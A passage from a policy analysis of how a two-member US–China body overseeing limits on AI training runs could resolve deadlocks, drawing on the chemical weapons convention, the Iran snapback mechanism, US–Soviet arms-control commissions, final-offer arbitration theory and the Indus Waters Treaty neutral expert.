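Consensus works worst when one of the two members is accused of cheating. Suppose China suspects a secret American training run. Under the MIRI draft, China would notify the United States, the Director-General and the council. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't satisfy China, it could ask the council for help, including a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

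The United States could block that request, because a challenge inspection needs consensus on the council and the accused government doesn't have to abstain. If it did agree, it would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but it could still object to the people on the team, since both the inspected country and the requesting country must approve them. Even with damning evidence, the council would need to determine that a violation had occurred before it could order more monitoring or call for sanctions. Lawyers might argue about whether such a finding is a "proactive" decision, but the draft provides no other voting rule for it. It is hard to see how a council with two members, one of them the accused, could serve as the "neutral arbitrator" that MIRI's *Summary* suggests it may be.

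If the accused government vetoed a challenge inspection, the other side would still have other sources of information. Each country would keep its own intelligence operation, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Inspectors from both countries would already be working at declared facilities. The veto would be a harder problem at undeclared sites, where challenge inspections matter most.

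The draft then lets a government act without the Executive Council's permission. If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, a member state may take *Protective Actions*. These can include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft treats force as a last resort, and except in an emergency a government must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The council reviews the action afterwards, but under consensus the government that attacked could block a finding against itself, just as the accused government could block the inspection.

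So the default in a serious dispute about compliance is that each government makes its own judgment and may use force. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They also think that writing the threat down deters cheating and makes it possible to limit abuse. Members would agree in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or to retaliate. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to keep that promise if the other bombs one of its data centres.

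The paper justifies consensus by arguing that US and Chinese participation matters most, and that powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. Leaving verification largely to the two governments gives each the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. The paper adds that an agreement is easier to change when few members have to consent.

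The earlier *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft gave one vote each to 15 council members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the members couldn't reach consensus on a proposed rule change within 24 hours, a majority decided. Under *Article X*, a majority could also approve a challenge inspection. This made ties easy to break, but it also meant the other members could outvote the United States and China together. Neither country has shown any interest in such an arrangement, so the later draft has a more realistic chance of getting both to sign, though the body it creates would be less able to act.

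### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed the voting rule. Under the convention's *Article IX*, any member state can demand an inspection anywhere in another's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The council can't delay the inspectors while it deliberates.

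Under the rule, those who want to prevent an inspection must find the votes to do so. Its extreme form is *reverse consensus*, in which a measure takes effect unless everybody agrees to stop it. The WTO adopts panel rulings this way, so the United States couldn't veto the steel rulings and had to appeal them.

The chemical weapons rule is difficult to copy in a body of two. Once the accuser and the accused have stepped aside, nobody is left to vote, so every inspection would go ahead, however frivolous the request. Reverse consensus has the same result, because the government that asked for the inspection would never vote to stop it. Either government could therefore act alone under reverse consensus, whereas ordinary consensus would give each a veto.

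That power would make no sense for training limits, since either government could raise the limit whenever it liked. It is more reasonable for inspections, where the accused country loses some secrecy and time but can clear its name. The founders would need some other protection against abuse. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and a cap like that would work without a vote. The chemical weapons treaty lets its council consider making a government pay for an inspection it requested in bad faith.

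The treaty's inspectors establish only the facts, and the council later considers whether anyone has broken the treaty. The inspected country can shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons and offer other ways to prove its innocence if it doesn't want to give full access.

In practice, governments have been very reluctant to use this right. None is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, still prepares for one and reported on its readiness in July 2025 (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge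 Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. This is a discouraging precedent for the MIRI draft, which relies on governments preferring inspection to force even though its inspections are harder to obtain.

The United States has also given itself a way to refuse inspections that the treaty obliges every member to accept. A 1998 U.S. law lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The President can also object to an individual inspector, and U.S. law bars courts from reviewing that objection. Refusing an inspection would put the United States in breach of the treaty, but the inspectors still wouldn't get in. Congress would probably want a similar clause in any law carrying out an AI agreement, and Beijing could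 simply instruct its officials to refuse.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed a default to get around the veto in the UN Security Council. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. So the deal provided that, after a formal complaint, the Council would vote on whether to *keep the sanctions lifted*. If no such resolution passed within 30 days, even because of a veto, the old sanctions would come back.

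Before reaching the Council, a complaint first had to go to a Joint Commission of the deal's participants (Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union), which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days. Each group could extend its own deadline only by consensus, so a single participant could refuse an extension and move the complaint to the next step.

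Either side could ask for an advisory board alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. Each side appointed one member, and the third was independent. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, and the commission then had up to five days to consider it. If the complaining government still wasn't satisfied and regarded the problem as "significant non-performance", it could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both. With the Council's 30 days, the whole procedure took about 65 days unless the participants extended it.

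The independent member could help persuade the two sides but couldn't rule against either, and the complaining government decided for itself whether the answer was good enough. The participants therefore got a fixed timetable without submitting to outside adjudication. China accepted these terms in 2015, when the Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously, though the conduct under review was Iran's.

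The first serious argument was about who could trigger the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, arguing that the Security Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Most of the Council, including China, disagreed, and the Council took no action.

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the mechanism themselves. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria. Nine members voted against it and two abstained. A week later a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

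China objected that the Europeans had no right to use the mechanism. With Russia and Iran, it called their notification legally and procedurally flawed, partly because in its view they had not gone through the required dispute steps. The Europeans pointed out that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020. The deal had no judge to settle this, so the two camps still disagree about whether the sanctions are legally in force. *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, reports that in July 2026 Moscow and Beijing again rejected Western attempts to act against Iran through the Council, now that its resolution on the deal had expired.

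The disagreement has practical effects. The returning sanctions needed no fresh vote, but the UN experts who monitored them did. In September 2026 the board of the UN's nuclear agency voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. The next day, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the two countries were resisting the revival of the committee that oversees the sanctions. On 17 September they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the committee's experts, despite 11 votes in favour (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Russia told the Council that the underlying resolution had expired on 18 October 2025. The sanctions remain in force, according to i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions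 monitoring against Iran* (2026).

A reversed default can therefore get past a veto once, but it can't make the losing side cooperate afterwards. An AI agreement would work better with penalties that the complaining government can impose by itself. For example, if Washington had relaxed its chip export controls as part of a deal, it could restore them without China's help, and China could do the same with its controls on rare earths. Automatic inspections are harder to rely on because the accused government has to let the inspectors in.

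### The American–Russian commissions

The closest precedents for a two-member consensus body are the commissions that Washington and Moscow set up to oversee their nuclear arms treaties. None of these commissions had a tie-breaker. Scher (2025) notes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the treaties were bilateral and created no third body to carry them out. The first commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, dates from 1972. Later treaties had their own, ending with the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Delegations from the two countries met in private, discussed complaints and worked out technical details.

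They were quite good at solving problems that both sides wanted solved. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union complained that the shelters American construction crews put over missile silos blocked its satellites' view. After discussions in the commission, the United States made the shelters smaller. The United States gave up little by doing so, and had its own reasons to discourage the hiding of silos.

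More serious accusations could go unresolved for years. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences didn't allow one of that kind. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The commission couldn't resolve the matter, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet foreign policy. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile forbidden by the treaty on intermediate-range weapons. The two governments argued about it in that treaty's commission and elsewhere until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

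New START's commission stopped meeting. Russia postponed a session planned for Cairo in November 2022, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, which expired in February 2026. In a two-member body with a consensus rule, either government can block decisions, and either can also prevent meetings by staying away.

The two powers could tolerate these deadlocks partly because each side's satellites could count the other's missile silos and see a radar the size of a large building. A few hidden missiles would also have done little to change the balance between countries that already had thousands of warheads. With AI, a satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. And a secret training run that produced a much more capable model might matter a great deal within months, whereas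 the argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years.

### Defaults in the three disputes

In the dispute over whether an American training run used 0.8 or 1.4 units, a consensus rule lets the United States refuse an inspection, so its figure stands even though China still doesn't believe it. The founders could instead reverse the burden of proof, so that a challenged run counts as over the limit, and the model stays out of use, until the company's records show otherwise. This would give Washington a strong reason to produce the records without an outsider ordering it to. But China could keep a successful American model out of use just by challenging it, so each side might need to be limited to one or two challenges a year.

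The founders have to choose which government will benefit if the two fail to agree on next year's training limit. It may already be too late to choose without knowing whom the default will hurt, since each government can guess how its own companies compare with the other's. A gradual schedule might be easier to accept than an abrupt lapse. The limit could change each year by a factor agreed at the start, unless both governments chose another number. Failing to agree would then harm each side less, but both would also feel less pressure to compromise.

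In the emergency, a consensus rule leaves the Chinese model running. Under MIRI's deadlines, which are fast by diplomatic standards, China could take five days to explain itself, but the United States has asked for a halt within three. The Director-General's emergency power covers changes to the rules, not orders to shut down an existing model. Even the chemical weapons procedure would be too slow to establish what had happened, since the inspection alone can last 84 hours.

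A reversed default could help if it were narrow. Either government could have the right to demand a halt of, say, three days, provided it halted a comparable model of its own for the same period. An American request made only to hurt a Chinese company would then hurt an American one too. China would still control the computers and could ignore the request, but it would be breaking a clear promise, whereas under a consensus rule it could refuse by voting no.

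The four questions from the previous section help explain why governments like consensus. It requires both governments to consent to each decision, involves no outside judge, and forces neither side to reveal secrets. It doesn't need a national security exception, since a government can veto anything that worries it. But these same features give the two governments no way to settle a serious disagreement.

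Reversed defaults do make an action compulsory, and they need no outsider to judge who has broken the rules. How much they reveal depends on the action. Restored export controls reveal nothing, a temporary halt reveals little, and an inspection might expose a company's methods. National security is a harder problem, because Washington kept the right to turn away chemical weapons inspectors even though it had no wish to keep chemical weapons, and it very much wants to keep its lead in AI. A reversed default that requires opening a data centre would probably include a similar right of refusal for each side. This right would be unnecessary if the default depended only on the complaining government's own actions.

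## A technical umpire from a third country

A *technical umpire* is an expert or panel from a third country whom the two governments choose together to answer a defined technical question. An umpire gives a deadlocked body an opinion from outside both governments. How much this helps depends on who the umpire is, how the governments choose one, what they ask, what information the umpire may see, and what effect the answer has.

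### Choosing the umpire

The umpire could be a person, a research institute or a state agency. A professor is probably the easiest for both governments to accept, since they can read everything the professor has published and no minister gives the professor orders. But one person can't audit a cluster of 350,000 chips. An institute has staff and equipment, though it may have American or Chinese funders. A state agency can guard secrets better than either, but its ministers can instruct it, and Washington or Beijing can threaten the ministers. A sensible compromise is a named individual who signs the answer and hires an institute's staff to do the work.

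If both governments must agree on the name, each has a veto, and the one that prefers the default outcome can reject every candidate. *Alternate striking* reduces this problem. The governments start with a list of, say, five names and take turns deleting one until one remains. Each deletes two, so neither has to accept anyone worse than its third choice. The UN's model arbitration rules use a variant in which each side privately deletes the names it objects to and ranks the others. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) found that participants in laboratory experiments manipulated a private procedure like this one. Participants got better results when one side picked a shortlist of three from the five names and the other chose from the shortlist.

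Somebody still has to write the list, and a government can refuse to strike names from it. The usual remedy is an *appointing authority*, an outsider who chooses if the two sides miss a deadline. Both governments are already subject to one at the World Trade Organization. If the parties to a case can't agree on panel members within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them. This is why Washington could stop the WTO's appeals by withholding its consent to new judges, but couldn't stop the panels. The claims tribunal between the United States and Iran also has an appointing authority to fill its third-country seats, which it needed because two of the Iranian arbitrators physically attacked a Swedish colleague in 1984.

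Both governments must also accept whoever appoints the umpire. Beijing would probably object to the president of the World Bank, who has always been an American, and this US administration would be unlikely to trust the UN Secretary-General. A more plausible choice seems to be the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that administers cases between states and has both countries as members. The governments could also draw lots between two nominees, as Britain and the United States agreed to do in the Jay Treaty of 1794.

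It would be safer to appoint three or four umpires when the agreement starts, before anyone knows which run will come under suspicion, and keep each in office until a successor takes over. A government that refused to agree on a replacement would then still have the umpire it disliked.

### The question and the evidence

In the hypothetical dispute over a past training run, the United States declares 0.8 units and China estimates 1.4. The governments could ask an umpire for the best estimate of the total, or only whether it was above the limit of 1, which would reveal less to Beijing about the company. They could also ask a narrower question, such as how many of the site's 350,000 chips were used for the run, because the two estimates differ on that number.

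The founders also need to say how sure the umpire must be. Suppose the limit is 1 unit and the evidence points to 1.1, with a standard error of 0.1 and normally distributed errors. The chance that the run exceeded the limit is then about 84 percent. An umpire asked whether it probably exceeded the limit would answer yes, but one who had to be 95 percent sure would answer no. If the founders leave the standard open, the governments will argue about it once they can guess which answer each standard would produce.

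The umpire could read the company's scheduling logs, electricity records and chip purchases in a secure room on the company's premises, and take away only the answer. China would have to trust the umpire without seeing the records, so it would want some assurance that they were complete. The umpire could check the records against each other, because 150,000 chips serving customers should leave traces in network traffic and invoices.

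The umpire's finding can be advisory, like the opinion of the advisory board in the Iran nuclear deal, or binding. A middle option is to let the finding stand unless both governments reject it. A deadline matters as much as legal force, because without one, a side that is allowed to continue the disputed activity can get its way by finishing before the umpire rules.

### Free choice or final offers

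For a question like next year's training limit, the governments must also decide how much freedom to give the umpire. China wants 1 unit and the United States wants 4. If the umpire may choose any number, and the governments expect it to be halfway between their positions, each has a reason to exaggerate. The United States could ask for 7 to move the halfway point to 4, the limit it wants. China would expect this and ask for a ban.

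In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits one number and the umpire must choose one of them, so the umpire cannot split the difference. The economist Carl Stevens proposed it for labour disputes in 1966, reasoning that a side making an extreme offer would risk losing outright.

The mathematics shows how far this works. Let *a* be China's offer, *b* the higher American offer, and *x* the limit the umpire privately thinks best. The umpire picks the offer closer to *x*, so China wins if *x* is below the midpoint, m = (a + b)/2. Neither government knows *x*. Let F(m) be the probability that *x* is below the midpoint, and f(m) the probability density there. The expected limit is

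E = a × F(m) + b × (1 − F(m))

The United States wants E to be high. If it raises its offer slightly, it gains in the cases it wins, which happen with probability 1 − F(m). But it also moves the midpoint up by half as much and so loses some cases it would have won, each costing it b − a. Its best offer balances the two effects:

1 − F(m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2

China wants E to be low, and the same reasoning gives it

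F(m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(m) must equal one half. Each side wins half the time, and for a normal distribution the midpoint is the umpire's expected view, μ. Putting one half back into either equation gives a gap of b − a = 1/f(μ). The height of a normal curve at its centre is 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard deviation, so

b − a = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.5σ

Brams and Merrill worked out this equilibrium in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration: There Is No Median Convergence* (1983). They showed that the two offers do not meet in the middle, contrary to a common hope.

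Suppose both governments expect the umpire to favour 2.5 units, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap between their offers is then about 1.25, so the offers move from 1 and 4 to about 1.9 and 3.1. If China offered 1.9 and the United States insisted on 4, the United States would win only about 19 percent of the time, and the expected limit would fall from 2.5 to less than 2.3.

| Uncertainty about the umpire's view (σ) | China's offer | US offer |
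|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 3.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 1.2 or more | 1 | 4 |

The last row shows that the method is weak when the subject is new. If nobody can predict an umpire's opinion about AI risk to within about a unit, the governments may as well submit the limits they originally wanted. An umpire who published in advance how they would decide would bring the offers closer together.

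This result assumes that both governments are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about the average outcome and would take an even chance of 1.9 or 3.1 as readily as a certain 2.5. It also assumes that they hold the same beliefs about the umpire, submit their offers at the same time and disagree about only one number, and that the offers don't change the umpire's opinion. A government that feared losing would make a more moderate offer and win more often. One that wanted to impress voters at home might prefer to lose with an extreme offer, but the model doesn't include that motive.

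### Evidence from wages and baseball

The field evidence comes mostly from pay disputes. New Jersey introduced final-offer arbitration for its police and firefighters in the late 1970s, but let the parties choose ordinary arbitration instead, often before the same arbitrators. In *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (1984), Ashenfelter and Bloom compared the two kinds of police case and found that the arbitrators applied much the same standards in both. The unions won about two-thirds of the final-offer cases, more likely because they made more cautious offers than because the arbitrators were biased. The theory predicts such caution from the side that is more afraid of losing.

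American baseball has used final-offer arbitration for players' salaries since 1974, and most eligible players settle with their clubs before a hearing. These settlements, which admirers often cite, are weak evidence that the method encourages agreement, since most players might also settle under another system.

Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison, and their results are less favorable to final-offer arbitration. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1992), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues had pairs of people bargain repeatedly over a number that one wanted high and the other low. If a pair failed to agree, an arbitration rule settled the number. Pairs facing final-offer arbitration failed to agree at least as often as pairs facing an arbitrator who could choose any number. Pairs failed much less often when there was no arbitrator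 and a disagreement left both with nothing. So a body that adopts final-offer arbitration should expect more moderate proposals, but not fewer cases for the umpire. It should also expect the governments to try somewhat less hard to agree with any umpire in place than they would if deadlock hurt them both.

Governments have used final offers with each other. Under the US tax treaty with Canada, a three-member board settles certain disputes by choosing one government's proposed figure. The United States therefore does not object in principle to being bound this way by a panel with a foreign majority, at least when a company's tax bill is at stake. China signed the 2017 multilateral convention on tax treaties but did not adopt its arbitration provisions.

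The method works badly for questions of fact. If the disputed training run was actually 1.05 units, it broke the limit. But an umpire who had to choose between the two declared figures would clear it, because 1.05 is closer to 0.8 than to 1.4. An umpire on a factual question should be free to give any figure, with its margin of error.

### The neutral expert for the Indus

India and Pakistan, two nuclear powers that have fought several wars, have had a technical umpire available since 1960 under the Indus Waters Treaty. The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and Pakistan most of the water from the three western ones. The western rivers flow through India first, and India may build hydroelectric dams on them, but the treaty restricts the dams' design so that India can't hold back or release too much water.

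The Permanent Indus Commission, which applies the Indus Waters Treaty, is an equal-seat body with one commissioner each from India and Pakistan. The treaty provides for deadlock: the commission handles "questions", a neutral expert settles "differences", and a court of arbitration hears "disputes" (World Bank, 2018). The expert's decision is binding. The World Bank helped negotiate the treaty and appoints the expert when asked.

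The two countries first used the expert in 2005, when Pakistan objected to India's Baglihar dam on the Chenab river. The Bank consulted both governments and appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineering professor. According to the Indian Embassy's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007), he met with the two governments five times, visited the dam and a hydraulic model of it, and compared the design with a database of about 13,000 dams. He gave his decision 21 months after his appointment, in February 2007.

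Lafitte mostly agreed with India. He accepted its gated spillway, the most contentious feature, but required three changes. India had to reduce the dam's *freeboard* (the height of the wall above the full water level) by 1.5 metres, raise the water intakes by 3 metres, and cut the *pondage* (the water it could store to vary the plant's output) from 37.5 million cubic metres to 32.56 million. Pakistan had calculated a limit of 6.22 million.

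Lafitte's figure was far closer to India's than to Pakistan's, so final-offer arbitration would have given India all 37.5 if both sides had made the same claims. Because he was free to choose his own figure, Pakistan got part of what it wanted. India announced that Lafitte had upheld its design. In Business Recorder's *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007), Pakistan's water minister said Lafitte had found that the design violated the treaty, and urged India to respect the verdict. Both governments could claim to have won, which probably made the ruling easier to obey.

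### A fight over who should decide

The next case went much worse. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration to examine two more Indian dams, Kishenganga and Ratle. In October India asked for a neutral expert to examine essentially the same designs. Pakistan had asked for a neutral expert on Baglihar, and his decision had gone well for India, so their opposite preferences this time were not surprising.

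India and Pakistan each argued that the other had mislabelled the problem. Pakistan wanted general rulings on what the treaty allows, which would also apply to India's future dams. India said the disagreements were about engineering. *The Indus Waters Treaty* (Sanan, 2025) reports that India refused to take part in setting up the court, and Pakistan refused to take part in appointing the expert.

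The deadlock was now over the appointments rather than the dams. The treaty didn't let the World Bank decide which procedure took priority, and in December 2016 the Bank paused both. India inaugurated the Kishenganga plant in 2018, during the pause. Five years of talks produced no agreement, and the Bank finally appointed both an expert and a chairman for the court in October 2022. An appointing authority for a US–China body would be of little use if it could decline to appoint, as the Bank did.

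The expert was Michel Lino, an engineer. Pakistan argued before him that India had just copied Pakistan's complaint and removed the legal parts, and that he would still have to interpret the treaty to answer it. In January 2025 he ruled that he could decide all of India's points. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Neutral Expert Issues Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to his Competence* (2025) reports that he found the points raised some questions of interpretation, but that these were incidental to whether each dam met the treaty's design criteria.

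Lino was surely right that nobody can apply a technical rule without interpreting it, and the choice of interpretation can settle the result. In 2007 Lafitte relied on modern engineering practice when he approved outlets low in the dam for flushing out silt. The court of arbitration was stricter in August 2025, holding that India's dams must follow the treaty's limits even where these depart from the best engineering practice, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025). The court also held that an expert's decision is binding only for the particular plant, whereas its own awards bind later experts. In May 2026 it ruled on how to calculate pondage, an issue also before Lino (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage*, 2026).

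An AI agreement would invite the same dispute, because measuring how much computation a training run used requires some interpretation. If a company trained a model, copied it and trained the copy further, somebody has to decide whether that was one run or two. Each government would call the question technical or legal depending on which forum it expected to rule in its favour. Mondaq's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration* concludes that a treaty with both an expert and a tribunal should fix which goes first and how far each must follow the other. The founders of an AI body could also write the main counting rules into the agreement, so that the umpire had less to interpret.

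### India stops taking part

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India also announced it was placing the water treaty "in abeyance". The two countries exchanged military strikes in May.

India then asked Lino to suspend the case. He refused in June because a suspension would have let one party alone decide when the proceedings stopped and started, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026). India replied that it could no longer take part. In November 2025 Lino held a five-day meeting in Vienna with only Pakistan present, but he continued to send India the papers and invite its comments.

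India had started this case itself. It had also won the argument over Lino's powers three months before the attack, and he had not yet ruled on the dams. The technical procedure was going fairly well, so India seems to have walked out because of a security crisis that had nothing to do with water, not because of bias or defeat. A clash near Taiwan could likewise lead the United States or China to abandon an AI umpire, however carefully they had chosen one.

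Lino's other difficulty was that India kept building. Pakistan asked him to get India to promise not to pour concrete for part of the Ratle spillway until after his next visit. In April 2025 he decided that he had no power to demand such a promise. He could only warn that India might have to alter finished work, and ask for updated construction schedules, which India didn't send.

On 31 August 2026 the court of arbitration ruled that the treaty remains in force and that neither country can suspend it alone. It also forbade India to raise the Ratle dam wall and power intake above specified levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision (Nukta, *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty*, 2026). India called the court "illegally constituted" and rejected the ruling (Associated Press, *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*, 2026). On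 20 November an Indian spokesman said there was "absolutely no change" in the government's position (The New Indian Express, *MEA says Indus Waters Treaty stance unchanged*, 2026).

Lino's case was still pending at the end of August 2026. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* shows that he has appointed a technical assistant and drawn up terms of reference for modelling specialists. He expects to give his final decision in July 2027, almost eleven years after India asked for an expert.

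The Indus Waters Treaty is only one example, and it differs from an AI agreement in ways that could make an umpire more or less effective. India builds all the disputed dams and Pakistan makes all the complaints, so India gains little from a strong umpire. The United States and China would each sometimes be the accuser and sometimes the accused, which gives both a reason to keep the umpire working. But violations of an AI agreement could be harder to investigate and correct. An engineer can still measure a dam ten years later and the owner can alter it, whereas a company can delete the records of a training run and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

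### Which countries could supply an umpire?

A suitable country needs people who understand large AI systems, and enough independence that neither power can assume it will do what the other wants. The countries with the most expertise tend to lack that independence. Britain's AI Security Institute has probably tested more frontier models than any other government body outside the United States, but Britain shares intelligence with Washington more closely than almost any other country does. Beijing would have similar doubts about Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, which all have AI safety institutes but are American allies. India has had an institute since 2025, but it has an unresolved border dispute with China.

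Singapore looks like the best single candidate. Its AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, belongs to an international network of such bodies and helped run the network's joint tests of AI agents in 2025. In April that year, Singapore brought together American, Chinese and other researchers, who agreed on priorities for safety research and published them as the *Singapore Consensus*. China is Singapore's largest trading partner, and American warships and aircraft use Singapore's bases, so Singapore has a lot to lose by offending either country.

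That balance is also a weakness, since both powers can put pressure on a small trading state. In February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, while American officials were asking whether such chips had reached China through Singapore. A Singaporean umpire might one day have to count chips that had passed through Singapore.

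Switzerland has a longer record as a go-between. It has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, it hosted US–China trade talks in Geneva in May 2025, and it supplied Lafitte. It has strong technical universities too. In September 2025 two of them and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on about 15 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the largest version needed about

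6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 0.6 percent of the limit in the invented disputes. The Swiss team has scheduled thousands of chips and accounted for their use, which prepares it well to audit a training run but much less well to judge what a model trained with 160 times as much computation might do.

Swiss neutrality can also be disputed. After Switzerland adopted European sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia stopped regarding it as neutral. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods, which it agreed in November to cut to 15 percent. That quarrel was about trade, but officials at a Swiss agency would have it in mind when they were about to rule against an American company.

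The United Arab Emirates has money, a specialised AI university and good relations with both powers, but its plans for huge data centres depend on American chips and partners. Brazil is more independent but has less experience with frontier models.

No country is both independent and expert enough for every kind of question, so it would be better to choose individuals than countries. A panel of three could include a Singaporean tester, a Swiss expert on supercomputers and an auditor from somewhere else, each serving in a personal capacity. For counting chips, the governments can put independence first, because many competent engineers could learn the job. The choice is harder for questions about a model's dangerous abilities, because most of the few people who know enough have worked for the companies or for allied governments. American and Chinese specialists might have to do that work together.

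### The umpire in the three disputes

The suspicious training run is the dispute best suited to an umpire, because the company's records should contain a definite answer. A panel already in office, with counting rules written in advance, could perhaps finish in a month or two if the company cooperated. The model should probably stay out of use until the panel rules. Otherwise the company could finish exploiting it first, as India has been able to build while Lino deliberates.

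A technical umpire would be poorly suited to choosing next year's limit. Final offers would bring the proposals of 1 and 4 units closer together, but the winning offer would still set national policy for both countries, and an engineer's opinion about acceptable risk is worth no more than a minister's. Suppose instead that the governments agreed to keep the permitted level of ability constant but disagreed about whether better training methods had made computation two or four times as effective over the year. The umpire could measure the improvement, and the limit would fall from 1 unit to between 0.5 and 0.25. Final offers would suit this task, provided the umpire wrote down its own estimate before seeing them.

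The Baglihar decision took 21 months, but the emergency leaves only 72 hours. An umpire could help only if they were on call, with clearance and computer access already arranged, and had a very narrow question to answer, such as whether the Chinese model is still running on machines outside its developer's control. Even then, China would have to let the umpire look. The umpire would also need the power, which Lino lacked, to ask for a temporary halt while examining the question.

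How well such an umpire would work depends on the four questions about compulsion, judgment, secrets and security exceptions. The most acceptable version would be advisory and report only facts. It would leave every decision to the governments and would not rule on anyone's rights, so it would avoid much of what Washington objected to at the WTO and Beijing objected to in the South China Sea arbitration.

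But the umpire would still need to see the company's records, and the United States has kept the right to turn away even chemical weapons inspectors, who only establish facts. Making the umpire's role advisory addresses the governments' objection to being judged, but not their objection to being searched. Letting the umpire read the records on site and release only a yes-or-no answer would help with the second objection, at least for chip counts.

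The hardest question is therefore whether the procedure can be compulsory. If each case needs fresh consent, the umpire will hear only the disputes that both sides already want to settle. Even with permanent consent, the accused government can still refuse to let the umpire in. The founders could accept this and discourage refusal by reversing the burden of proof. Either government could then turn the umpire away without giving a reason, but the United States, for example, would have to choose between keeping its company's records secret and deploying the model.

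## Joint fact-finding panels

In *joint fact-finding*, experts from both governments examine the same evidence, using a method agreed in advance, and report together. A technical umpire can be right and still fail to convince the losing government, because nobody that government trusts saw the evidence. With equal numbers on each side, though, the experts can split just as the governments did. The panel ends a deadlock only if the evidence brings the experts to agreement and they then convince their governments.

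### How a panel works

In joint fact-finding, the two sides of a dispute choose the questions and gather the evidence together. Mediators developed the procedure largely for environmental disputes, in which a mining company and its neighbours, for example, might each hire their own scientists. According to MIT's *Joint Fact-Finding*, there is almost always more than one reasonable approach to a technical question, so each side usually relies on the data that suit it and discounts the rest.

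In the invented dispute about a past training run, the governments would first write down the exact question, including the dates covered and whether failed attempts and later fine-tuning count. They would then agree on the method: which records to use, how to estimate FLOP from them, how to calculate the margin of error, and what to assume if records are missing. They need to settle both the question and the method before anyone opens the records. Washington could probably learn what an American company's records contain before Beijing could, so it would be fairer to put the method in the founding agreement.

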